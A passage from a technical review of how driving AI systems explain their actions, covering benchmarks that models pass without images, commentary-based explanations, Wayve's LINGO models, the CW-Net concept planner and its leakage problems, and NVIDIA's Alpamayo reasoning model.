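|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
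| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without seeing the road, while the other three did much worse. Scores below the 33% expected from guessing could mean that a model often declined to choose, which would be a sensible response to a black image. The human score is a rough guide because people answered questions about only 15 of the 200 moments.

Xie and colleagues report that, on open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without images. Its advice on what the car should do scored 75.8 out of 100 with the original images and 73.2 with black ones. Qwen2-VL 72B again differed, with its score for predicting other road users' movements falling from 49.4 to 5.6.

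The models had two ways to get answers right without seeing the scene. "Going ahead" was correct for half of the multiple-choice questions in the table, and LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer every time. The questions also identified each object by its camera and its position in the image, which made some answers easier to guess. When Xie and colleagues marked the object with a red box in the image instead, Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy without images fell from 56.5% to 50.0%. With the images it was 56.0%, only six points better than always answering "going ahead".

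In the original DriveLM data, "going straight" was the answer to about 79% of the questions about the car's own future movement, an imbalance that DriveBench reduced. DriveLM-Agent, which was trained on the original data, correctly answered 95.6% of the original questions about other objects' movements when given images, and 90.7% when given no visual information. BDD-X has a similar imbalance, since most of its actions are stopping or driving ahead.

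A result of 95% on a curated dataset means little until researchers also report the score without images. For DriveLM-Agent, the images added only about five percentage points. Even a model that scores the same with and without images might have used them when it had them and made different mistakes.

Xie and colleagues tested written answers, and they note that it is unclear whether their findings apply to models that output trajectories. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In *MIRAGE* (2026), four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, though the benchmarks were general and medical rather than about driving.

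*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tested whether models abstain when they lack the evidence to answer. Many questions left the road user visible but removed something essential, such as the earlier frames that showed whether it was moving. Models had the option to abstain, but five recent open models answered anyway in 30% to 71% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of questions about motion correctly when it had the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only 1% of these questions.

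After training on matched pairs of questions with and without the evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B answered without enough evidence in under 2% of cases, down from 51%. The test scenes were new to the model but came from nuScenes, like the training scenes.

### How curated clips differ from live traffic

Researchers choose which moments go into a dataset. According to *WorldVLM*, DriveLM's annotated moments capture meaningful actions such as lane changes, stops and starts. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe BDD-OIA as a set of complicated scenes extracted from BDD-X. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended on a long history, a faint turn signal, or overlapping or hidden objects. They also favoured cases that GPT-4o could interpret. This made the test fairer to models that see a single image, but turn signals and hidden objects are a normal part of driving.

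BDD-X is less selective because its videos are a random subset of a larger collection. However, a model can score well on a random sample by giving the most common answer. Balancing the sample misrepresents how often each situation occurs. A manufacturer cannot tell from either kind of score how many wrong explanations passengers would hear in an ordinary hour of driving.

In a curated dataset, the conditions are also known in advance. Gangisetty and colleagues hand-picked weather images to cover labelled conditions, including 26 rainy scenes and 16 foggy ones, and derived the correct answers from labels already in the data. A car in live traffic, however, has to detect for itself that fog or dirt has made its images unreliable. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the type of image damage from a list, it was right only about 40% of the time.

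Models may also do worse with unfamiliar places and question formats. Dolphins, a driving model trained mainly on footage from the same collection as BDD-X, scored below 10 out of 100 on two of the four question types in DriveBench, which uses nuScenes images. A deployed car will also encounter roads unlike those in its training data.

Short clips can cut off the cause of an action. A driver may slow down because of a sign that passed before the recording began, and DriveBench normally gives models only a single moment. Annotators, however, can see what happens next. Those who worked on BDD-X could pause the video and move backwards and forwards through it. One reason they gave for a car slowing down was that it was about to merge onto a busy highway, which a viewer could confirm by watching a little longer. The text generator also used frames from the whole segment to write a reason. A car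 that explains itself while driving can't use later frames, and the Chain of Causation labelling rules behind Alpamayo are meant to keep such hindsight out of its training data.

The correct answers often depend on work done after the drive. Nguyen and colleagues derived their answers from human annotations, tracks that follow each object over time, and detailed maps, none of which the tested models received. In live traffic, those annotations don't exist when the car explains its action, so nobody can check the explanation against them until later.

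## Explanations learned from drivers who speak while driving

BDD-X's annotators had to infer a driver's reasons from video. In *commentary driving*, drivers say aloud what they notice, how they judge it and what they intend to do, so the reasons come from the drivers themselves. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor doing this in London and built a system that produces explanations in his style. Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving models, later trained a language model on its drivers' commentary and tested that model's successor on public roads.

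### What the instructor said

The instructor, an experienced commentary driver, drove several London routes in a car fitted with cameras, other sensors and a cabin microphone. For their analysis, Omeiza and colleagues chose three one-hour videos containing 87 stops, 31 lane changes to the right, 29 to the left and many stretches of driving straight ahead.

His comments mostly followed the same order. He began with what he had noticed, naming the type of road user, what it was doing and where it was. Then he announced his plan, sometimes with the road rule behind it. Once the car was moving steadily again, he made general remarks, such as about unusual buildings. When there was a lot going on, he mentioned only what he found most relevant. He also explained what he had decided not to do, such as going around a bus, which would have put him behind a vehicle that was already there.

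Some of the driver's reasons would have been hard to get from an observer. He held back in one tight spot partly because his vehicle was large, and said he might have gone ahead in a small sports car. But even drivers' own accounts may not reflect their actual reasons. This driver sometimes stated his plan only during or after the manoeuvre, and Omeiza and colleagues note that experts can struggle to explain their actions.

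### From a labelled scene to a sentence

The instructor's commentary shaped the form of the system's explanations more than their content. Annotators labelled what each road user in the videos was doing and whether it had influenced the car. The researchers built their reference explanations from these influence labels rather than directly from the commentary.

They then turned each video frame into a table row with five inputs. Three described the most important road user in the car's own lane, in the oncoming lane, and in a neighbouring lane going the same way. The fourth was the traffic light, and the fifth was the car's plan, meaning the action it took a few frames later. From these inputs, a model had to predict whether the car was stopping, moving straight on, or changing lanes to the left or right.

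The model was a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. The forest was more accurate than a single decision tree.

Each explanation comes from one path through one tree. The method keeps the trees that voted for the winning action and picks the one containing the features that recur most often across them. It then merges repeated tests along the path, so that "below 50" and "below 10" become "below 10". The merged conditions are the candidate causes.

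To choose between the candidates, the researchers used Tree SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Write M(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are available. With N inputs, the contribution of input i is a sum over every set S of the other inputs:

φᵢ = (1/N) × Σ [M(S with i) − M(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S, so dividing by it gives every set size equal weight.

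Suppose a car stops behind another vehicle at a red light, and the model has only two inputs, the light and the vehicle ahead. The probability of "stop" is 0.3 with neither input, 0.8 with the light alone, 0.5 with the vehicle alone and 0.9 with both:

- Light: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.45
- Vehicle ahead: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.8)] = 0.15

The method keeps the cause with the largest contribution, plus any other cause that falls less than 50% short of it. The vehicle falls 67% short, so only the light goes into the sentence. The study includes a real scene like this one, for which the system produced "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". ("Ego" is the car itself.)

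To produce a counterfactual, the method looks for the nearest leaf with a different action, or with the action the user asked about. It then finds the test where the two paths split and reverses its result. Users can lock an input to keep it unchanged in the counterfactual. In the red-light scene, the researchers locked the car's plan, and the counterfactual was that the car would move straight on if the light were green and the lane free. Without the lock, the system could have produced the unhelpful counterfactual that the car would move if it planned to move.

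Each explanation also comes with an uncertainty score, the *entropy* of the leaf:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the leaf's training frames that show action i. If a leaf holds 18 stops and 2 moves, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. A leaf with only stops scores 0, and a leaf split evenly among all four actions scores 2. The red-light explanation scored 0.45. The median in the study was 0.95, about the entropy of a leaf with 63 frames of one action and 37 of another.

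### How good the explanations were

The forest predicted the right action for 75% of the test frames, and did better on stopping and moving than on lane changes. Always answering "move" would have been right about 35% of the time. The 75% may be an overestimate, because the researchers assigned individual frames to the training and test sets at random, so nearly identical frames from one manoeuvre could have landed in both. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis that includes the London study, describes each action as two to four seconds of video sampled six times a second.

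Twenty people with UK driving licences then rated explanations for 12 four-second videos, three for each type of action. On average, 14 of the 20 judged the reason for a stop fully correct, but only 2.3 did for a lane change to the right. Omeiza and colleagues concluded that explanations of stopping and moving were more plausible than explanations of lane changes. The counterfactuals fit that conclusion less well, because those for moving were rated lowest of the counterfactuals, with an average of 6.7 people judging them correct, against 13 for stopping.

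In two of the published examples, the system's explanations of lane changes were wrong. In one, the forest misclassified a lane change to the right as driving straight on, and the explanation was that the car was moving straight because the light was green. In the other, the car moved into the left lane, and the explanation was that its next goal was to move into the right lane. Omeiza and colleagues point out that the car's lane ran into roadside buildings. None of the five inputs represented buildings, so the explanation could not include them.

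The entropy score would not have reliably revealed these mistakes either. The nonsensical reason for moving left had an entropy of 0, the best possible score. The misclassified lane change scored 0.83, the worst of the four published examples but still better than the study's median. Entropy measures how mixed the actions in a leaf are, so a leaf with only one action scores 0 even if the sentence built from it makes no sense.

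The wider results were also mixed. Measured against the reference explanations, low-entropy generated explanations scored much better than high-entropy ones for right lane changes (0.594 against 0.348 on BLEU-4), but they scored worse for moving straight on (0.537 against 0.693).

### Whether this explains a self-driving car

Omeiza and colleagues concluded that their results indicate "the possibility of explaining the actions of AVs in the real world", and that further work could make the method deployable. Although the traffic was real, the instructor chose every action, so the experiment did not explain any decisions made by a self-driving car.

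In his thesis, Omeiza calls the explanations "approximate", because the forest only stands in for whatever chose the action, and says that nobody can guarantee their faithfulness. He acknowledges that the explanations concern a human's decisions, but argues that the method should transfer to self-driving cars because developers often train driving models on human driving and the same road rules apply to people and machines.

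The method probably transfers, since engineers could fit the same kind of forest to a self-driving car's own records, but the results may not. A network trained on the instructor's driving might learn to stop for the brake lights of the car ahead and give little weight to traffic signals. The forest would still produce the sentence about the red light, and drivers would still rate it correct. Omeiza also chose Tree SHAP over a rival technique because its explanations scored higher on BLEU, a criterion that favours plausibility.

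People also did much of the explaining before the forest received any data. If a lane contained several road users, the researchers kept only the one that had influenced the car most, so the forest never had to choose among them. A deployed system would have to make that choice itself, from detections that may be wrong. The team used a version of this explainer in its virtual-reality passenger study, but in that study the researchers set how often the explanations misidentified something.

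Another experiment in the thesis comes closer to testing faithfulness. Omeiza trained tree-based models to predict collision risk from records of Lyft's self-driving cars, then explained the models' predictions. In one scene, the predicted risk was 0.49. According to the explanation, it would fall below 0.3 only if, among other things, the other road user travelled faster than about 6.8 m/s. When Omeiza changed that speed to 7 m/s, the predicted risk fell to 0.26.

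This is good evidence that the explanation was right about the model, though the model only scored risk and did not drive. But the explanation would have meant little to a passenger. For example, one of the causes it gave was that "beta6", an angular speed, was between 0 and about 16 radians per second.

In *Explainability*, guidance from the same Oxford research, Omeiza and Kunze list several ways to test faithfulness, including changing a system's inputs and observing its behaviour. They report that research on autonomous driving has mostly relied on user studies instead.

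The full collection of London recordings, the SAX dataset (short for Sense-Assess-eXplain), covers 9.5 hours of driving and 811 actions, with the instructor's transcribed commentary and data from the car's internal network. Its annotators marked whether each road user influenced the car and whether the instructor mentioned it. Comparing the two labels would show how often an observer and the driver pick out the same cause, which BDD-X can't show.

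### LINGO-1 and its 60%

In September 2023, Wayve released LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving and answers questions about it. Wayve trained the model on commentary from expert drivers. The Decoder compared its commentary to a driver thinking aloud.

LINGO-1's output did not drive the car. Wayve's *Driving with Language*, the 2024 announcement of LINGO-2, calls LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator". It could therefore describe a manoeuvre perfectly and still be wrong about why the driving model had made it. Early reports made the connection between the text and the driving sound closer than it was. The Decoder described LINGO-1 as inserting textual logic between perception and action, and Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer*, reported that it could take users through the reasoning behind its driving actions.

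Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Prakash that LINGO-1 was "not perfect". He said it was about 60% as accurate as humans, and that this figure had doubled in a month. The article does not define accuracy. Three months later, Wayve's researchers published a benchmark that makes such a figure easier to interpret.

### LingoQA and its automatic judge

*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents about 28,000 four-second driving videos with nearly 420,000 questions and answers. The questions cover what the car is doing and why, what deserves attention, and what is in the scene.

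Language models wrote most of the answers in the dataset, although the paper describes its driving reasoning as coming directly from drivers. For one part of the dataset, Wayve's driving operators labelled events with short notes such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". The researchers combined these notes with data from perception software and had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from them. For the other part, annotators described three half-hour drives second by second, and GPT-4 turned the descriptions into questions and answers. Because the operators' example says "should stop", it justifies stopping but doesn't establish what made the car stop.

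People wrote the test set, which has 500 questions about 100 videos and two reference answers per question. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers collected more answers and generally sided with the majority.

The researchers trained a small text classifier, called Lingo-Judge, to score a model's answers. Given the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, it estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two reference answers, and the score is the higher of the two probabilities. Unlike BLEU, Lingo-Judge can accept a correct answer that shares few words with the reference.

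Lingo-Judge agreed with human labels on 95% of held-out answers, compared with 91% for GPT-4. Marcu and colleagues also had people rate the answers of 17 models, and Lingo-Judge ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for BLEU. A full evaluation took about 10 seconds with Lingo-Judge and more than 13 minutes with GPT-4.

A near-perfect ranking can still hide large errors for individual models:

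| | Average human rating | Lingo-Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Wayve's baseline model | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| LLaVA, not trained on LingoQA | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| FUYU | 17.7% | 45.4% |

FUYU tended to give long answers, and Marcu and colleagues found that Lingo-Judge could score long answers highly even when they were wrong. They had trained Lingo-Judge on short answers in the style of their annotators, using questions from the test set, and they don't expect it to work well on new questions.

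The baseline model's 60.8% is close to the figure Kendall gave for LINGO-1, although the two systems are not necessarily the same. A language model trained on LingoQA without images scored 38.8%, so much of the baseline's score could be achieved without them. Images still helped far more than they did for DriveLM-Agent, where they added five percentage points. But the baseline made little use of movement. Its score fell only to 57.0% when it received one frame instead of five, while the human score fell from 96.6% to 81.8%. With one frame, people mistook parked cars for traffic and missed traffic light changes.

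Lingo-Judge isn't given the video or any information about the driving model, so it can't measure faithfulness. Marcu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering, not driving decisions. Researchers continued to use the LingoQA benchmark despite these limits. *V3LMA* (2025), a study of language models for driving, chose it as the only available dataset with video annotations.

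### LINGO-2 on public roads

LINGO-2 connected the text to the driving by joining a vision model to a language model, so that one system outputs both a path for the car and a commentary on its decisions. Wayve tested it in Ghost Gym, a simulator that uses neural networks, and on public roads. According to Wayve, it was the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

That was an advance on LINGO-1 because the same system produced the commentary and chose the path. The commentary still might not have been faithful, since the path need not depend on the text. Wayve also promoted language as a way to control the car, but obeying "turn left" shows only that instructions affect the car's driving. The reasons the car gives for its own decisions need a separate test.

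Wayve called the results "a strong initial signal" of what aligning explanations with decisions could achieve. Its announcement gives no figures to support this, such as how far the car drove, how many explanations anyone checked, how many were wrong, or how often the commentary contradicted the manoeuvre. Everything in it could be based on a few successful drives with sensible commentary.

Researchers from Wayve later published work on the contradiction problem. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that question answering is useful for driving only if it is aligned with the model's actions, since the answers could otherwise contradict what the model does. The driving data came from towns in the CARLA simulator rather than real roads, and the public-road tests were reported without error figures.

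By 2025, Wayve was presenting LINGO mainly as a tool for its own staff. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) describes it as a model that can narrate its driving and answer questions, so engineers "and eventually passengers" can ask the car to explain its decisions. Wayve's test cars in London still carried legally required safety drivers, and Nissan was due to add Wayve's driver-assistance technology to its cars in 2027.

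Starting with engineers keeps unproven explanations away from passengers, but engineers are also the most likely to change the software in response to them. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an undated interview, Kendall said developers of driving systems can't just add more data and hope hallucinations go away. He wanted an architecture that is safe by design and a robust case for the safety of the car's behaviour. Wayve could begin to make a similar case for LINGO's commentary by publishing how often it is wrong on the road.

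## Named concepts inside the planner of a real self-driving car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) presents CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), a planner that has to use concepts people can name to choose the car's path. LINGO-1 and the decision trees fitted to the London drives, by contrast, had no part in choosing the path. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, ran CW-Net in a real car. They say earlier studies were theoretical, gave explanations that did not faithfully reflect the car's reasoning, or took place only in simulation. They cite LingoQA as an example of language models that explain driving after the fact.

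### From a list of objects to a choice of path

The original planner receives a list of detected objects from the car's perception software. It then works in four steps:

1. It generates 146 candidate trajectories. Fixed rules produce 143 of them, and a network that predicts how traffic will move adds three.
2. That network also summarises the scene as a list of numbers, h.
3. For each candidate τᵢ, a further network combines h and τᵢ into another list of numbers, zᵢ.
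4. A reward layer, R, converts zᵢ into a score, which is higher the more closely the candidate resembles human driving. The car follows the candidate with the highest score.

The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour.

CW-Net replaces R with a concept classifier, C, and a new reward layer, R′:

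cᵢ = C(zᵢ), then r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ contains one value for each concept. The car follows the candidate with the highest r′ᵢ, and a dashboard shows that candidate's concept values as percentages.

Kenny and colleagues used two lists of concepts. The first had eight: left, right, straight, slow, stopped, intersection, "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to another vehicle". The second had ten, including "Close to cyclist", pedestrian, traffic light and stop sign. Each recorded scene was labelled with the concepts that applied to it. Some labels follow from simple measurements. For example, a scene counts as "Close to another vehicle" if the gap is under 3 metres. The first list had 500,000 labelled scenes and the second had 3 million.

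Only C and R′ learn during training. Half of the training objective rewards C for matching the labels, and the other half rewards the whole system for picking the same trajectory as the original planner. CW-Net is therefore meant to drive exactly like the original, including its mistakes.

PW-Net, an earlier system from the same group, compared the current situation with *prototypes*, which are specific example scenes. CW-Net uses general types of scene instead. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this has a disadvantage, because CW-Net can indicate that the car stopped because the scene resembled those with a stopped vehicle ahead, but not why the scenes count as similar.

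### What "faithful by construction" covers

R′ receives only the concept values, unlike the trajectory generator in a model that writes a reasoning trace. Nothing else can influence which candidate is chosen, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful.

The guarantee applies to the full set of values for all 146 candidates, while the dashboard shows only the winner's. Suppose R′ simply added the value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" to twice the value for "slow", and there were two candidates:

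| | Approaching stopped vehicle | Slow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The car would brake, and the dashboard would show 90% for the stopped vehicle and 30% for "slow". Most people would conclude that the car braked for the vehicle, although only "slow" distinguished the two candidates. In the real R′, which is a small neural network, a stopped vehicle could make slower paths score better. Engineers could check whether this happens by changing one concept value and recalculating the scores, but Kenny and colleagues report no such test.

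The guarantee also covers only the choice between candidates. It does not cover the software that generates them or any safety system that overrules the planner afterwards, both of which mattered in the real car.

### Driving performance and concept accuracy

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner in closed-loop simulations of 2,986 scenarios from nuPlan:

| Scenario | Progress relative to the human driver: original | CW-Net | No at-fault collision: original | CW-Net |
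|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (968) | 93.9% | 94.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Slowing from high speed (1,099) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Starting from rest (919) | 73.6% | 74.1% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Adding the concept layer caused essentially no loss in the planner's performance. But the planner was weak, and was at fault for a collision in about a fifth of the starts from rest. The team chose a highly experimental system partly to have more surprising events to explain.

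The concept classifier did much worse. The researchers tested it on 5% of the labelled data, which they had kept out of training. *Precision* is the share of detections that were right, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier detected:

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.10 | 0.81 |
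| Pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Close to cyclist | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Four out of five detections of a stopped vehicle were false, as were 97 out of 100 detections of a pedestrian. The paper also reports a mean accuracy of 54%, but this is probably not the share of correct answers, because the "accuracy" equals the average of precision and recall, within rounding, for all 13 concepts with separate figures.

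An explanation can still be faithful when the detection is false, as when a car mistakes a signpost for a cyclist. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful, because a planner's concept values would show if it couldn't tell red lights from green ones. That helps an engineer who can check the scene, but a passenger who sees "pedestrian" on the screen can't know how often that reading is wrong.

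### Three events in a real car, and a fourth

The road trials took place on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver, an engineer and a researcher in the car. The paper refers to one experienced safety driver in the tests and to later interviews with four. It describes three events in detail but does not give the number of routes or runs.

In the first test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver assumed that the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the reading fell and the car set off again. However, this test used a different version of the system, in which the original planner drove and the concept classifier ran alongside it, so the design did not guarantee that the explanation was faithful. Moving the car also changed more than its distance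 from the parked vehicles, so the test could not isolate that distance as the cause.

In the second event, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, though there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same speed and concept readings. This ruled out the cone as the cause, but it is weaker evidence that the planner was reacting to a vehicle that wasn't there, because anything else at that location could still have made the car stop.

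In the third, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them. A rule-based backup system had stopped the car. The low reading was a valuable warning, but the concepts could not explain the stop, because the car did not execute the planner's trajectory.

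Tomov (2026) nevertheless writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist event described in the same article is a counterexample.

In a fourth event, the car braked for no visible reason and "Approaching stopped vehicle" was again active. Kenny and colleagues left this event out of their main results after finding that a failure in the trajectory generator, not the concept, had caused the braking. They suggest that the explanation helped lead them to the fault, which may be true, but anyone who accepted the dashboard's explanation would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

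Of the four events, only the one with the cone involved both the faithful version of the system and a stop that its concepts may have caused. The trials show that such a planner can run in a real car, although the car did not drive itself in live traffic, and that its readings can prompt people to ask better questions. They can't show how often the readings mislead, because the team selected notable events and did not report how many events there were in total.

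### Whether people understood the car better

Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the events to 120 people online and excluded one who failed the attention checks. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and the other received the sentence "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken theory. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a large and statistically significant difference.

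The survey measured whether people gave up a wrong theory, not whether they could predict the car's behavior. For the fourth event, the explanation also had a statistically significant effect even though the concept it named had not caused the braking, so a wrong explanation can evidently change people's minds too.

*Nature* published a later version of the research on 2 September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the system was trained on 130 million labelled scenes. The new user studies were better suited to the question, according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. One tested whether explanations helped nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts anticipate what the car would do. Another analysed data from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about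 speed and steering, a much fairer baseline than a generic sentence. Participants' predictions improved, including for surprising events in the larger study.

Tomov describes collecting data on public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown reports that a person was driving for those recordings, so they were not a trial in live traffic. It also reports that the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept. They say they tested it with one type of planner and a limited set of scenarios, and that drivers took time to interpret its percentages.

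### When a concept carries more than its name

The most serious objection to CW-Net is *leakage*, which occurs when a concept's value contains useful information that its name does not convey. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal condition. Write y for the correct output, cⱼ for the true label of concept j and ĉⱼ for the value the model computes. There is leakage about the task if

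I(ĉⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model could, for example, use tiny variations in the "traffic light" value to record which path is best. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not make a model perform worse.

CW-Net's results suggest that it leaks. With the second list of concepts, its "ranker accuracy" was 95%, which is apparently how often it picked the original planner's trajectory. Seven of the ten concepts describe the surroundings, such as whether a stop sign is near, and the other three are broad speed ranges. Those facts alone could hardly identify one trajectory out of 146, so the exact concept values must carry finer detail. Some of that detail may be harmless, such as a higher "fast" value for a faster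 trajectory. But the "pedestrian" value is wrong in 97% of detections, so it may well encode something other than pedestrians.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. This would probably hurt CW-Net's performance, because many of the 146 candidates would get the same answers and therefore the same scores. Engineers could at least test for leakage, as researchers did in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining their image classifiers. After this, a classifier that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. One type still did much better, because its final layer used information from continuous concept values. CW-Net's final layer also receives continuous values.

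Direct evidence came in November 2026 from Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net research, is also an author of this paper. The researchers tested CW-Net in a simple racing game and an aircraft simulator. They took situations whose labels differed in one respect, such as a left turn and a straight road, swapped concept values between them a few at a time, and measured how far the output moved. They then calculated what share of the movement came from concepts that were actually present:

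| | Concepts present | Share if all concepts counted equally | CW-Net | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 1 of 3 | 33% | 33.1% | 89.8% |
| Aircraft | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50.0% | 94.5% |

CW-Net recognised the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time, but the concepts it detected had no more influence than those it didn't. The absence of a concept can be a legitimate reason for an action, as when a car keeps going because the road is clear. Rountree and colleagues also did not test Motional's planner. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the concept with the highest percentage on the dashboard caused the car's action.

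Their new method, CCW-Net, mainly improves on this by making absent concepts contribute nothing. In the racing game, it raised the mean squared error in copying the original driver's actions from 0.0015 to 0.042, although the car still got round the track. Representing each concept with 16 numbers instead of one reduced the error to 0.0025, but the share fell to 75.3%.

### Causes missing from the list

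If the real cause of an action is not on the list of concepts, it can influence the action only through concepts that are. A shadow that the perception software mistook for an object could appear on the dashboard as a stopped vehicle. Rountree and colleagues removed one concept at a time from CCW-Net, and in the aircraft simulator the share fell from 97.3% to between 79.9% and 94.6%. That is a fairly mild effect, but four concepts cover much more of the simulator task than ten cover of city driving.

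Adding concepts is not a safe solution either. When the researchers added a placebo concept, it accounted for about a third of the effect in both simulators, despite training intended to prevent this.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts from an end-to-end driving model instead of listing them beforehand. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal numbers into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper uses these features to explain the scores of individual candidate trajectories, and adjusts the features to improve the driving without retraining the model. This could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to list, but someone still has to name each feature, and the name can be wrong.

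### Labels in a new city

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net's readings at two sites, a car park with tight lanes and a large test track. As expected, "left" and "right" were more active in the car park and "straight" was more active on the track. But the system was strongly biased towards "stopped" and "Close to another vehicle", and "Approaching stopped vehicle" was higher on the open track because of problems with the trajectory generator. Results from two private sites are little evidence of how CW-Net would perform in a new city. A 3-metre gap is the same everywhere, but the perception software may register a pickup zone or a traffic light differently in another place.

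MIT News attributes accurate recognition "in a wide range of settings" to the larger training set. A manufacturer could check this by labelling recordings from the new city and measuring precision and recall for each concept before showing any of them to drivers. If the results were poor, it could retrain the concept layer on local labels, but those would need to be very accurate. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, the share of the effect carried by the concepts present fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, but CCW-Net's recognition of concepts barely changed, so an accuracy check alone would have missed the damage.

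## Alpamayo, a model that writes a reason before each trajectory

CW-Net can only give reasons from a short list of concepts, so its dashboard could never display "traffic cone" or "pickup zone" as a reason. A model that writes sentences isn't limited to such a list. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a model of this kind, an NVIDIA VLA that writes a short reason and then outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026.

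Like LINGO-2, Alpamayo-R1 produced text and a path while running in a car on public roads. But NVIDIA published much more than Wayve did about how it trained its model to give reasons, and it released a version that outsiders can test.

### From camera images to a path

According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the released version takes in four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) uses these inputs to write a reason, for example that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. A separate decoder with 2.3 billion parameters then produces the trajectory as 64 positions at 0.1-second intervals, covering 6.4 seconds.

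The decoder starts with random numbers and refines them into a plan a, which holds an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) for each of the 64 time steps. With x for the images and motion history and c for the reasoning trace, each refinement is

new a = old a + δ × v(old a, x, c)

where v is the correction that the decoder computes and δ is the size of the step. With δ = 0.1, the decoder makes ten corrections. Simple equations of motion then convert the plan into positions. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the plan starts with an acceleration of −2 m/s², for instance, its speed 0.1 seconds later is 9.8 m/s.

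Because the correction depends on x as well as c, the reason can influence the trajectory, but nothing in the design forces it to.

### What was wrong with earlier labels

NVIDIA's researchers found three faults in the written reasons that earlier driving datasets supplied for training:

- **Vague behaviour.** One label described a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ended with "Please be cautious". A driver could be cautious by braking, steering away or just watching, so the label doesn't match any particular trajectory.
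- **Superficial causes.** Labels cited sunny weather or a wide road, which were true of the scene but didn't explain what the car did.
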